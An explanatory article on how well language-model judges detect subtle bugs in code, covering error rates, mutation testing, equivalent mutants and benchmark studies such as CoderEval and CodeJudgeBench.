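# Whether language-model judges catch subtle bugs in working code

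## What does it mean for a model to judge code?

A code judge is a large language model that receives a program and a specification, which describes what the program must do, and decides whether the program does it. The specification can be one sentence of English or many pages of requirements. A program is correct if it gives the required result on every input the specification allows, even if the code is slow or ugly, and buggy if it fails on even one. Most judges reach their verdict by reading alone, without anyone running the program or giving them a list of expected results.

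Studies word the question differently. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave models a requirement and a Python function and asked for a YES or a NO. Longer versions of the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repaired program. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) supplied a description, the function's signature (its name and inputs) and a candidate implementation, and asked for a rating of 0 or 1. They left out any reference solution because a reviewer at work would not have one. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave models a specification and one module in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and asked for an answer of "correct", "buggy" or "abstain", with a confidence level and a short reason.

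A model acts as a critic when it is asked to describe the faults in code, with or without a verdict. Commercial review tools act mostly as critics, attaching comments to particular lines. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (March 2026) reports that its Copilot reviewer offers feedback in 71% of reviews and makes no comment in the other 29%. The lack of comments may mean that the code is correct or that the model missed a fault.

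### One function in three versions

Suppose a function's specification is to return how many numbers in a list lie between two limits, lo and hi, inclusive, where lo is never above hi. Here are three attempts in Python.

```python
from bisect import bisect_left, bisect_right

def plain(xs, lo, hi):
    return sum(1 for x in xs if lo <= x <= hi)

def mutant(xs, lo, hi):
    return sum(1 for x in xs if lo <= x < hi)

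def unusual(xs, lo, hi):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return bisect_right(s, hi) - bisect_left(s, lo)
```

The plain version goes through the list and counts every number that passes both comparisons. The mutant is a copy with the second `<=` changed to `<`, the kind of small change that software can make by a fixed rule. This is a bug because the specification includes the upper limit. The mutant's count is too low by one for each occurrence of `hi` in the list, and it is correct on every other permitted input.

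The unusual version looks very different from the plain one. It sorts the list and then uses binary search, which finds a position in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. It searches twice, once to count the entries that are at most hi and once to count those below lo. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the count that the specification requires.

| List | lo | hi | Right answer | Plain | Mutant | Unusual |
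|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 5, 9] | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [1, 5, 9] | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [1, 2, 3] | 3 | 1 | 0, if the input is allowed | 0 | 0 | -1 |

All three functions return 1 for the range 2 to 6, so the mutant goes unnoticed. With the range 2 to 5, the number 5 is the upper limit, and the mutant returns 0.

In the last row, lo is above hi. No number is both at least 3 and at most 1, so a function that had to handle this input should return 0. The unusual version finds one entry that is at most 1 and two entries below 3, and returns 1 - 2 = -1. This is not a bug, because the specification rules out such limits, but it would be one without the words "with lo never above hi". A judge that overlooks those words will therefore reject a correct program, and can even produce a real input on which the program misbehaves. A judge can just as easily make the opposite mistake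 and accept a program that fails, by assuming a guarantee the specification doesn't give.

### Reading instead of running

Running the mutant on the second row of the table shows in a fraction of a second whether its output is correct. A test suite is a collection of such inputs and their expected results that a computer can check a program against automatically. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) distinguishes execution-based checking, which runs the code, usually through tests, from execution-free checking, which covers judges and other methods that score code without running it. Execution-based checking measures what the program actually does, but someone may have to set up an environment for each case. Execution-free checking is easier to run, but it can be less reliable and sometimes scores code on its style when it should score what the code does.

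Setup is often the obstacle to running tests. A one-line function needs only Python, but a change to a large project needs the right versions of the software it depends on, a way to find the relevant tests, and scripts to run them and interpret the output. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Dockerless* that even advanced automated pipelines manage this for only a limited share of projects, and that many private, corporate or old code bases have no reproducible environment or no thorough tests. Jin and Chen make a similar point about code review, where the only information available may be the code and a requirement written in ordinary language.

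Even when tests exist, they can be too weak to trust. Crupi and colleagues checked the 230 Java problems in CoderEval, a collection of programming tasks with tests, and found nine for which an empty function passed. For another 17, a function could pass by returning a fixed value such as null or 0. The table above has the same weakness, because a function that always returned 1 would pass both of the permitted rows.

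Some deployed reviewers both read and run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer at OpenAI that can search the whole code base and execute code. They found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than when it saw only the changed lines. Results for a judge that only reads code may not hold for this kind of tool, so it needs a separate test.

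### Where judges are in use

Judges score the output of other models. A developer can have a model write ten versions of a function and keep the one a judge rates highest, and a researcher can use a judge to compare two models on tasks that have no tests. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes point-wise judging, in which the model scores a single program, from pair-wise judging, in which it picks the better of two. Choosing between the plain version and the mutant differs from judging the mutant alone, because seeing the two side by side draws attention to the one symbol that differs, and the judge can choose without deciding whether either program is correct. Mahmud points out that a real reviewer has no correct version to compare with.

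Verdicts also serve as rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For programming tasks, the score has usually come from running tests, which *SWE-RM* (2025) describes as limited by noisy test suites and sparse signals. A pass-or-fail result gives a nearly correct program the same zero as nonsense. Instead of running tests, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) asked another model, Kimi-Dev-72B, whether a patch (a set of edits meant to fix a problem) did the same thing as the patch a human wrote. The reward was the probability that Kimi-Dev-72B assigned to "YES".

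Zeng and colleagues built a more elaborate judge for the same purpose. It first writes a few questions about the repair, such as where in the project the fix should take effect and what else it could break. Copies of the model then search the project's files for answers, without running any of the code, and a final step turns the evidence into a score between 0 and 1. The team used the scores to select 4,000 of 16,000 recorded attempts as training examples, and then as the reward in reinforcement learning. Both this judge and the one in *Nemotron-Cascade* were given a known good patch, which makes their task easier than judging from a specification alone. The patch may also make judging harder in one way, since a correct repair can look quite unlike the reference, as the unusual counting function looks unlike the plain one.

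Most programmers encounter model judges in code review. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a shared code base, submitted for review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes how the author opens the request, one or more reviewers inspect the changes and comment on particular lines, and the author revises, after which the changes are added to the code base or the request is closed. Models now write code faster than people can review it, and companies have turned to models to review it too. By March 2026, Copilot did more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and over 12,000 organizations ran it automatically on every pull request. Trębacz and colleagues report that a model reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI, and that as of October 2025 the same system handled more than 100,000 a day from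 outside the company.

The AI product that reviews code is often the same one that wrote it. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure warrants some caution.

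Reviewers also tend to lack the clear specification that researchers provide. Trębacz and colleagues write that a deployed reviewer has to work with incomplete specifications and changing conventions. For the counting function, the promise about lo might be unwritten and known only to the programmer who calls it.

### Counting the errors

A judge can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate:

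- **False acceptance rate** = buggy programs judged correct ÷ all buggy programs judged
- **False rejection rate** = correct programs judged buggy ÷ all correct programs judged

Suppose a judge accepts the plain version and rejects both the mutant and the unusual version. Its false acceptance rate is 0 out of 1, and its false rejection rate is 1 out of 2.

When every buggy program has a correct partner written to the same specification, the two form a matched pair, and a stricter score becomes possible:

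- **Pair accuracy** = pairs with both verdicts right ÷ all pairs

The same judge is right when the mutant is paired with the plain version but wrong when the mutant is paired with the unusual version, so its pair accuracy is one half.

Pair accuracy is useful because it gives no credit to a judge that always returns the same answer. A judge that calls every program buggy catches every bug and has a false acceptance rate of zero, but it also rejects every correct program. Its pair accuracy is zero, even though half of its verdicts on matched pairs are right. A judge that tosses a coin for each program scores about 25%. A detection rate alone (the share of buggy programs that a judge flags) is therefore very weak evidence that the judge can tell good code from bad.

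Some models miss few bugs but also reject much of the correct code. Mahmud tested 12 models on 114 pairs of circuit modules, each with a correct and a buggy version. GPT-4.1 accepted only 2 of the buggy modules and Claude Haiku 5.5, without extended thinking, accepted 4, so GPT-4.1 would rank higher on missed bugs alone. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 67 of the correct modules, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 2. GPT-4.1 judged both modules correctly in 40.4% of pairs, compared with 94.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

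Whether a missed bug or a false alarm matters more depends on how the judge is used. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks during training, to catch as many mistakes as possible, but would rather a reviewer in everyday use miss some bugs than raise too many false alarms. They consider a comment worth making only if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability that it is right, exceeds the effort of checking it plus the harm of a false alarm, multiplied by the probability that it is wrong. The result also depends on how much of the incoming code is already correct.

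Researchers use the term "false positive" in opposite senses. Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive answer, so a false positive is a buggy program that the judge accepted. Crupi and colleagues do the same. Mahmud treats "buggy" as the positive answer, so a false positive is a correct program that the judge rejected. Jin and Chen report a false negative rate of 26.2% for GPT-4o on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. This is the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected when asked for only a yes or no, though a reader used to bug detectors will take it for the share of bugs missed. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion.

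### Verdict, location and explanation

A correct verdict is the least a judge can achieve, and the reason given for it can be false. For example, a judge might label the mutant "buggy" and claim that it crashes on an empty list, when it correctly returns 0. A better answer locates the fault in the comparison with hi, but it can still explain the fault wrongly, for instance by claiming that the comparison should exclude more numbers. A correct explanation states that the function leaves out numbers equal to hi. Ideally, it also gives an input that anyone can use to confirm this, such as [1, 5, 9] with the range 2 to 5.

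Studies that count only verdicts cannot tell these answers apart. Jin and Chen therefore had GPT-4o compare each explanation with the recorded type of the bug and its symptoms, and note whether the two matched, conflicted or were unrelated. Mahmud audited all 1,309 cases in which one of the models he tested correctly called a module buggy. Two models sorted the explanations into those that named the real defect, those that asserted a nonexistent defect and those too vague to assess. A third model settled disagreements, and a human checked every explanation in the "nonexistent defect" group. Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B did worse. It called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them.

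A model can be right that code has a bug but wrong about what the bug is, which matters to a programmer trying to fix it. In one of Mahmud's cases, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module whose reset logic was wrong, but they identified a legal piece of syntax as the error and didn't mention the reset. An engineer who followed that advice would rewrite a harmless line and leave the bug in place.

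## How are bugs planted in working code, and how sure are the labels?

To measure false acceptance, researchers need programs they know to be buggy. The easiest way to get them is to add bugs to working programs, because the researchers then know where each bug is and already have the correct version to pair with the buggy one. Software testers developed this technique, called mutation testing, to grade test suites long before language models existed.

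### Mutation testing

A mutation testing tool makes many copies of a working program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every mutant. If a test gives a different result on a mutant than on the original, it has killed that mutant. A mutant that survives every test may point to behaviour the suite doesn't check. The suite's score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that behave differently from the original. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) traces the idea to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. It became a field of research later in the decade, with papers such as *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978).

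Nobody can try every possible bug, but the inventors of mutation testing gave two reasons to think that small changes are enough. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write code that is correct or nearly so. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) states more exactly that either the program computes the intended function or some program "close" to it does. A tester then only has to rule out those close programs. The second, the coupling effect, is the claim that tests which catch simple errors usually catch complicated ones too.

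Budd and colleagues illustrate coupling with a FORTRAN routine that sorts data into intervals. Gould and Drongowski had planted an error that made the routine use the upper limit of the data as the number of intervals. One mutant of this faulty routine replaces a variable with the constant 1 in a comparison much further down. Killing that mutant requires data with an upper limit below 1. On such data, the planted error makes the number of intervals zero or less, and the routine reaches outside its array. A test that catches the trivial change therefore also exposes the planted error. In later experiments on small programs, which Jia and Harman summarize, tests that killed the single-change mutants also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three changes.

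The coupling effect is about tests that a computer runs, so it gives no reason to expect that a judge that notices a swapped operator will also notice a misunderstanding spread over several functions. The competent programmer hypothesis is also open to doubt. The Shape of Code's *Mutation testing its days in the limelight are over* (2021) points out that researchers often cite the hypothesis as a reason to think mutants resemble real mistakes, although the paper they cite is about choosing test data.

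### The usual rules

Testers call a rule for making mutants a mutation operator. The FORTRAN system that Budd and colleagues described had 23 of them. Most of the common ones fall into a few families:

| Kind of change | Original | Mutant | Results differ when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | `if age >= 18` | `if age > 18` | age is exactly 18 |
| Arithmetic | `a + b` | `a - b` | b is not 0 |
| Boolean | `if a and b` | `if a or b` | exactly one of the two is true |
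| Boundary | `for i in range(n)` | `for i in range(n + 1)` | the extra pass has an effect |
| Return value | `return total` | `return 0` | total is not 0 |

The last column roughly shows how subtle each bug is. The comparison mutant is wrong only for age 18, while the arithmetic mutant is wrong for almost any pair of numbers. Subtlety also depends on the surrounding code, since a program that never receives the age 18 will never show the comparison bug.

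Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) used rules like these to build a large test for models in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*. They started with 637 Python and 670 Java programs, each at least 50 lines long and with a plain-language description. They planted four kinds of bug: off-by-one loops, swapped boolean operators, swapped arithmetic operators and misplaced return statements that end a function early. Each bug occupied one line, and the team spread the bugs over all four quarters of the programs. The software that planted each bug recorded the faulty line, and a model then had to name that line.

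One of their examples is a solver for the N-queens puzzle, which asks for ways to place n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. Before placing a queen, the solver uses loops to check the diagonals for other queens. The planted bug changes `n` to `n-1` in one of these loops. The code still looks like a normal diagonal check, but it stops a row early and misses a queen on the bottom row.

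### Mutants written by language models

Rule-based tools change code without regard to its purpose, and many of the mutants they produce are useless because they don't run or they fail the simplest test. Researchers have therefore turned to language models to write the mutants. One early tool, µBERT, hides a piece of the code and has a model fill the gap. Another, BugFarm, finds the parts of a program that a model gives the least attention and plants the bug there. Neither tool gives the model the program's existing tests.

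In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave a model a problem statement, a correct solution and the few tests that came with the problem. There were on average 7.7 tests for each HumanEval task and 3 for each task in MBPP, another set of short Python problems. They asked the model to add a subtle, realistic bug so that the program would still pass all of those tests but fail on other valid inputs. Before answering, the model had to look for a gap in the tests, plan a small change and trace the changed program through each test.

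A computer ran each mutant on the original tests. The survivors then faced a much larger hidden set from EvalPlus, an extension of the two benchmarks with 80 times as many tests for HumanEval and 35 times as many for MBPP. The team counted a mutant as a success, here called valid, if it passed every original test and failed at least one hidden test. For comparison, they ran the same prompt without the tests and also ran mutmut, a rule-based tool for Python. These are the results for the 164 HumanEval tasks:

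| Source of the mutants | Mutants | Didn't compile or timed out | Failed an original test | Valid | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the tests | 164 | 7 | 4 | 144 (87.8%) | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without the tests | 164 | 0 | 143 | 20 (12.2%) | 1 |
| mutmut | 2,841 | 1,063 | 1,473 | 126 (4.4%) | 179 |

On MBPP the valid shares were 79.1%, 23.0% and 5.7%. All five models did better with the tests than without them, although GPT 4.1 Mini, the weakest, reached only 31.7% on HumanEval. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could see why an attempt had failed and try up to twice more, its HumanEval share rose to 98.2% with the tests and 83.5% without. Mutmut makes each mutant much faster, but so few are valid that each valid one took 54 seconds of running time, compared with 37 seconds for GPT 5.1 Codex Mini.

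Seeing the tests helped models write bugs that got past them, but it did not make the valid mutants subtler. The typical valid mutant from a model that had seen the tests failed between 10% and 30% of the hidden tests, about the same as for models that hadn't seen them. Kiele and colleagues also found no clear difference in subtlety between the models' valid mutants and mutmut's.

A mutant that fails an original test doesn't help improve the test suite, but it is useful for testing judges because the failure proves it has a bug. Of the 164 mutants that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote without the tests, 163 are certain bugs by this measure, compared with 148 of those it wrote with the tests. More than half of mutmut's mutants also fail an original test. Mutants that pass a few ordinary tests are probably more like the bugs that reach a reviewer, but their labels depend on how good the hidden tests are.

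### Bugs planted by hand and ready-made pairs

People can also plant bugs. Gould and Drongowski did this in the FORTRAN routine, and OpenAI later had people do it to train and test its critic, CriticGPT. A person can pick a mistake that suits the program and write down exactly what is wrong. But the work is slow, and most researchers who need matched pairs start with an existing collection.

Jin and Chen collected more than 1,400 programs for more than 700 tasks from three sources. HumanEvalPack supplies a correct and a buggy solution to each HumanEval task, with labels for the bug's type and symptom. QuixBugs contains algorithms with known defects and their corrections. MBPP has only correct solutions, so Jin and Chen took buggy code from another collection. Some of that code was incomplete, and they finished it with the remaining lines of the correct solution. Those added lines could happen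 to fix the bug, so a failing test is needed to confirm that the finished function is still buggy.

They then sorted all the bugs into six categories: missing logic, excess logic, operator misuse, variable misuse, value misuse and function misuse. In the counting function from the previous section, writing `<` for `<=` is operator misuse, and comparing x with lo twice would be variable misuse. These labels let a researcher see which kinds of bug a judge misses, as well as how many.

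Models may have been trained on public bug collections, including the answers. Haroon and colleagues did not use Defects4J and BugsInPy, two well-known sets of real bugs, because earlier research suggests that both are in models' training data. Planting new bugs avoids this problem even when the original programs are public.

### Changes that change nothing

A planted change can turn out to be harmless. This function adds up a list:

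```python
def total(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    i = 0
    s = 0
    while i < n:        # mutant: while i != n
        s += xs[i]
        i += 1
    return s
```

The mutant replaces `i < n` with `i != n`. Since `i` starts at 0 and goes up by one, it reaches `n` exactly, and both loops stop there. The two versions therefore return the same sum for every list. This is called an equivalent mutant, and a judge that calls it correct is right even if the answer key labels it as a bug.

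The same change would be a real bug if the surrounding code were slightly different. If i went up by two, it would skip any odd n, and the mutant would run off the end of the list. If the user supplied n and the specification allowed negative values, a negative n would make the mutant crash in the same way, while the original would return 0.

No general method can decide whether a mutant is equivalent. Take two functions that differ only in the value they return:

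```python
def original():
    q()
    return 0

def mutant():
    q()
    return 1
```

Here q stands for any program. The two functions return different numbers if q finishes normally, but they behave identically if q runs forever, because neither returns anything. A method that could decide equivalence for every mutant could therefore also decide whether any given program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that. Budd and colleagues reached the same limit by considering test generation. If a tool could always produce tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant, anyone could decide equivalence by running the original and the mutant on those tests.

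Many individual cases are still easy, like the loop above. But while one wrong result is enough to prove that a mutant is buggy, a mutant can give the right result on a million inputs and still not be equivalent, so proving equivalence takes a different kind of evidence.

Equivalent mutants are common enough to distort results. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates that 4% to 39% of all mutants are equivalent. If 10 of the 100 "buggy" programs in a test are equivalent mutants, a perfect judge will accept those 10 and have a measured false acceptance rate of 10%.

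### Can models spot the harmless ones?

Shu and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on 3,302 pairs of Java functions and 1,088 pairs of C functions, each pair consisting of an original and its mutant. They removed the comments, used half the pairs for training and tested on the rest. They asked chat models to answer yes or no to whether the two functions always give the same output. They also took small models specialized in code and trained them further on labelled pairs, as classifiers for this task.

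Each model's score is the average of two F1 scores, one for equivalent mutants and one for non-equivalent mutants. The F1 score for equivalent mutants combines the share of a model's "equivalent" verdicts that are right with the share of equivalent mutants it finds. The best trained classifiers reached 86.6% on Java and 91.6% on C. GPT-4, prompted without examples, got 53.6% on Java and 19.4% on C. Five in six of the C test pairs were equivalent, so a score that low means GPT-4 called nearly all the pairs different.

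The share of correct answers also varied with the mutation operator. The prompted models below are Qwen2.5-Coder for Java and GPT-3.5-Turbo for C, neither of which received examples:

| Change made by the mutant | Language | Prompted model | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert `++` or `--` | Java | 72.6% | 92.1% |
| Replace a comparison | Java | 77.9% | 91.3% |
| Replace an arithmetic operator | Java | 86.1% | 95.0% |
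| Insert `++` or `--` | C | 30.3% | 96.1% |
| Insert an absolute value | C | 18.5% | 100% |
| Replace a comparison | C | 46.6% | 83.5% |

On Java, the prompted model did about as well overall as answering "different" every time would have, because 85% of the test pairs were not equivalent. The trained classifiers clearly did better, but they had an advantage because their training and test pairs came from the same 19 Java and 18 C programs.

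One member of the team also sorted 129 of the language models' wrong answers by cause:

- **Side effects and language rules (37).** Most of these involved `++` and `--`, which change a variable as well as reading it. A model called `(int) --fdist` equivalent to `(int) fdist`, although the first subtracts one before converting the number.
- **Overlapping comparisons (33).** Two comparisons can agree on some values and disagree on others. In collision-avoidance code, a model accepted `== MINSEP` in place of `>= MINSEP`, so that any separation above the minimum fails the check.
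- **Forgotten facts (32).** The answer depended on something that earlier lines had established, such as i starting at 0 in the loop above.
- **Algebra (19).** The two versions computed the same value by different routes, and the model didn't see it.
- **Reversed comparisons (8).** Half of these swapped a comparison for its exact opposite, such as `>=` for `<`, and half for its mirror image, such as `>=` for `<=`.

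These rates are probably a poor guide to current models, because the study's version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023 and Shu and colleagues did not test any model trained to reason at length before answering. The types of failure are likely to persist longer than the percentages, because avoiding each one requires working out what the code does with particular values. Prompted models of that generation are not reliable enough to remove equivalent mutants from a benchmark.

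### Vague specifications and weak tests

The safest way to remove equivalent mutants is to keep only mutants that fail a test. The labels then depend on the tests, which are correct only if they match the specification.

Kiele and colleagues examined how reliable labels are when they depend only on tests. Across both benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 542 mutants when it could see the tests, and 65 of them passed every original and hidden test. A researcher who trusts EvalPlus would label all 65 correct. One of the team checked them by hand and found that 49 were real bugs the hidden tests had missed and only 9, less than 2% of the 542, were equivalent. For the other 7, the problem statement didn't specify the right answer.

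One MBPP task of the last kind is to write a function that merges three dictionaries, which are tables that pair each key with a value. The task description doesn't specify which value to keep when a key appears in more than one dictionary. If a mutant keeps a different value from the reference solution, a judge has equally good reason to reject it as a bug or accept it as a legitimate choice, but the benchmark would still mark one of those verdicts wrong.

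The line between a vague specification and a weak test is unclear. One of the 49 "real bugs" is in a function that counts how often a piece of text occurs in a longer one, and it shows only when the piece is empty. The team treated this as a gap in the tests, but the correct count for an empty piece is debatable. One person did all the sorting, so the split between 49 and 7 is approximate. The team also did not check by hand the 443 mutants it had counted as valid, and some of these may have failed a hidden test only on an input for which the description doesn't specify the correct result.

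Haroon and colleagues dealt with vague descriptions by keeping a planted bug only if at least one of their ten models could find it, reasoning that a description must be good enough if a model can locate the fault from it. The rule also throws out any well-specified bug that is too hard for all ten models, so the remaining bugs are easier than the full set they planted. A benchmark that keeps only mutants with a failing test would similarly leave out the 49 bugs that passed EvalPlus's tests, which are among the subtlest in the collection.

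Weak tests can also mislabel the correct half of a matched pair. Researchers usually take the original program to be correct because it passes its tests, but Crupi and colleagues found tasks whose tests an empty function could pass. In hardware, the simulator that runs the tests can also introduce errors. If the original contains an unnoticed bug, a judge that finds it is scored as wrongly rejecting correct code, which raises its false rejection rate. Equivalent mutants make judges look too lenient by raising the false acceptance rate. A benchmark can contain both kinds of mistake, and they don't cancel out because they affect different rates.

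## Can a judge tell a working function from a broken copy and a harmless rewrite?

Crupi and colleagues compared judges' verdicts on ordinary functions with test results. They then took functions that two judges had accepted and showed those judges a broken copy and a harmless rewrite of each. The judges caught far more of the planted bugs than of the ordinary mistakes, but they also rejected many of the harmless rewrites.

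### Eight judges against the test results

CoderEval has 230 Java tasks and 230 Python tasks, each with a reference solution. The team first dropped 20 Java and 39 Python tasks whose reference solution failed its own tests. They also dropped the 26 Java tasks mentioned earlier, which an empty function or a fixed return value could pass, and one Python task that a bare `return None` could pass. That left 184 Java and 190 Python tasks. These checks catch only the most obvious weaknesses in the tests, since a wrong function that does a little more than return null may still pass.

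Eight models (three sizes each of DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama, plus GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo) then wrote solutions. With the human-written reference solutions, there were 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, and every model judged all of them, including its own. The team tried four prompts, and the choice of prompt made little difference. The main results come from one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, then feeds the reasoning back and asks for a yes or a no.

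To compare the verdicts with the test results, the team used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

- **Kappa** = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the judge's verdicts always match the test results, and 0 when they match no more often than if the judge had accepted the same number of functions at random. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, scored 0.21 on Java and 0.10 on Python.

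A kappa of 0.21 is low, as an example with round numbers shows. GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. Given 100 of each, it would accept 72 correct functions and reject 50 wrong ones. That makes 122 of 200 verdicts right, or 61%, compared with 50% for random verdicts. Kappa would be (0.61 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.22, close to the reported figure.

| Judge | Language | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Kappa |
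|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Java | 50% | 28% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Python | 35% | 54% | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | Java | 79% | 18% | 0.03 |

The smallest model accepted nearly every function, correct or not. GPT-4-turbo was too lenient on Java and too strict on Python, where it rejected more than half of the correct functions.

The judges did no better on the 80 Java and 58 Python tasks that need nothing outside the standard library. The team repeated the analysis on these tasks because many CoderEval functions call other code that the judge cannot see, which could have explained the poor results.

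### Causes of the wrong verdicts

The team also read 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each judge. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge missed wrong behaviour, such as a missing check for null that the description explicitly asked for. In another 32%, the judge didn't know that a correct solution needed particular code from elsewhere in the project. Ambiguous descriptions accounted for 27%, which Crupi and colleagues don't regard as real failures by the judge. These percentages pool all eight judges, so they don't show how many of GPT-4-turbo's mistakes were excusable.

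The most common cause of false rejection, at 33%, was that judges criticized statements that did not appear in the function or said it lacked a feature it had. In another 19%, they misread what a statement does. Less often, they objected to something other than correctness, such as speed. In a few cases the judge was right, and the function was wrong but had passed the tests.

### Did the judges prefer code written by models?

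Crupi and colleagues also measured how far each judge overrated or underrated code from each source. They scored each verdict as 1 for accept or 0 for reject, subtracted 1 if the code passed its tests or 0 if it failed, and averaged the results. For GPT-4-turbo on Java, the average was −0.47 for human-written functions and between +0.19 and +0.41 for functions from the eight models. All eight judges underrated human code and overrated model code. The researchers suggest that human code looks less natural to a model than code written by that model or another one.

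Part of this pattern comes from how the score works. Every human-written function passed its tests, because the team had removed the ones that didn't. A judge could only match the tests on those functions or underrate them, so their score can't be positive. Much of the model-written code failed, which gave a judge many chances to overrate it. Even a judge that guessed at random would appear biased against human-written code.

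Comparing only correct functions is fairer. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which were correct. It wrongly rejected 28% of correct Java functions from all sources, and the published figures imply a rate of roughly 20% for the correct ones that models wrote. The gap is therefore real, but unfamiliar style may not be the cause. The human solutions cover every task, while the correct model solutions cover only tasks that a model could solve, which are probably also easier to judge. Separating the two explanations would require human and model solutions to the same tasks.

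GPT-4-turbo also overrated its own code slightly more than other models' code, but the effect was negligible.

### A mutant and a rewrite of the same function

A judge can accept a correct function by luck. To see how much GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo understood, Crupi and colleagues took 332 functions that passed their tests and that both models had accepted, 236 in Java and 96 in Python. A mutation tool called Universalmutator made altered copies of each function, and the team picked one at random. They then wrote a behaviour-preserving rewrite of each original, using the first method in this list that fitted:

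| Rewrite | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or the reverse | 59 | 3 |
| Swap the two branches of an `if` statement | 45 | 23 |
| Swap two statements that don't affect each other | 45 | 30 |
| Reverse a true-or-false variable everywhere it is used | 0 | 2 |
| Rename a local variable to `var` | 42 | 23 |
| Add a statement that has no effect | 45 | 15 |

A judge that understood the original function should reject the mutant and accept the rewrite. The study doesn't report how often each judge did both for the same function, but the other figures limit this pair accuracy to the range shown in the last column below.

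| Judge | Language | Mutants rejected | Rewrites rejected | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Java | at least 88% | 21% | 67% to 79% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Python | 97% | 36% | 61% to 64% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Java | at least 88% | 46% | 42% to 54% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Python | at least 88% | 54% | 34% to 46% |

A judge's detection rate means little without its rate of false rejections. GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the mutants, but it also rejected 36% of the Python functions after an edit that didn't change their behaviour. It might have rejected a similar share of the mutants after any edit, so that share of its catches is not good evidence that it saw the bug. The gap between the two rates does suggest that it often responded to the bug itself. The evidence is much weaker for GPT-3.5-turbo, which rejected about half of the rewrites.

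The rewrite figures are uncertain because the team did not ask for a second verdict on the unchanged originals, and a judge may answer differently when it sees the same code twice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found that verdicts can also change with the wording around the code. One GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing the better of two unit tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when the prompt contained a distraction. Some rewrites may therefore have been rejected more because the judge was inconsistent than because of the edit. On the other hand, the sample contained only functions that both judges had already accepted. Rewrites of the correct functions that GPT-4-turbo had rejected the first time would probably have been rejected more often.

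The mutant figures are also uncertain, because Crupi and colleagues report no check for equivalent mutants. Shu and colleagues cite a range of estimates that would make about 4 to 37 of the 96 Python mutants equivalent. GPT-4-turbo accepted only about 3, so at least one of the rejections counted as a catch would be wrong.

The experiment used only one random mutant per function, so it also can't show which kinds of bug the judges miss. Many random mutants are not subtle, which may be why GPT-4-turbo missed at most 12% of the Java mutants but half of the wrong Java functions in the main experiment. Both judges are also old models by 2026 standards.

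### Newer judges on short programs

*CodeJudgeBench*, which Jiang and colleagues published in the same month, uses mistakes that strong models made on programming-contest problems. It has 5,352 pairs: 2,103 of solutions, 2,409 of attempted repairs and 840 of unit tests. For solutions and repairs, one program in each pair passes every test and the other fails at least one. The team asked 26 judges to pick the correct one from each pair, shown in both orders. Guessing would score 50%.

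| Judge | Reasons at length first | Solutions | Repairs | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 53.2% | 57.9% | 53.3% |

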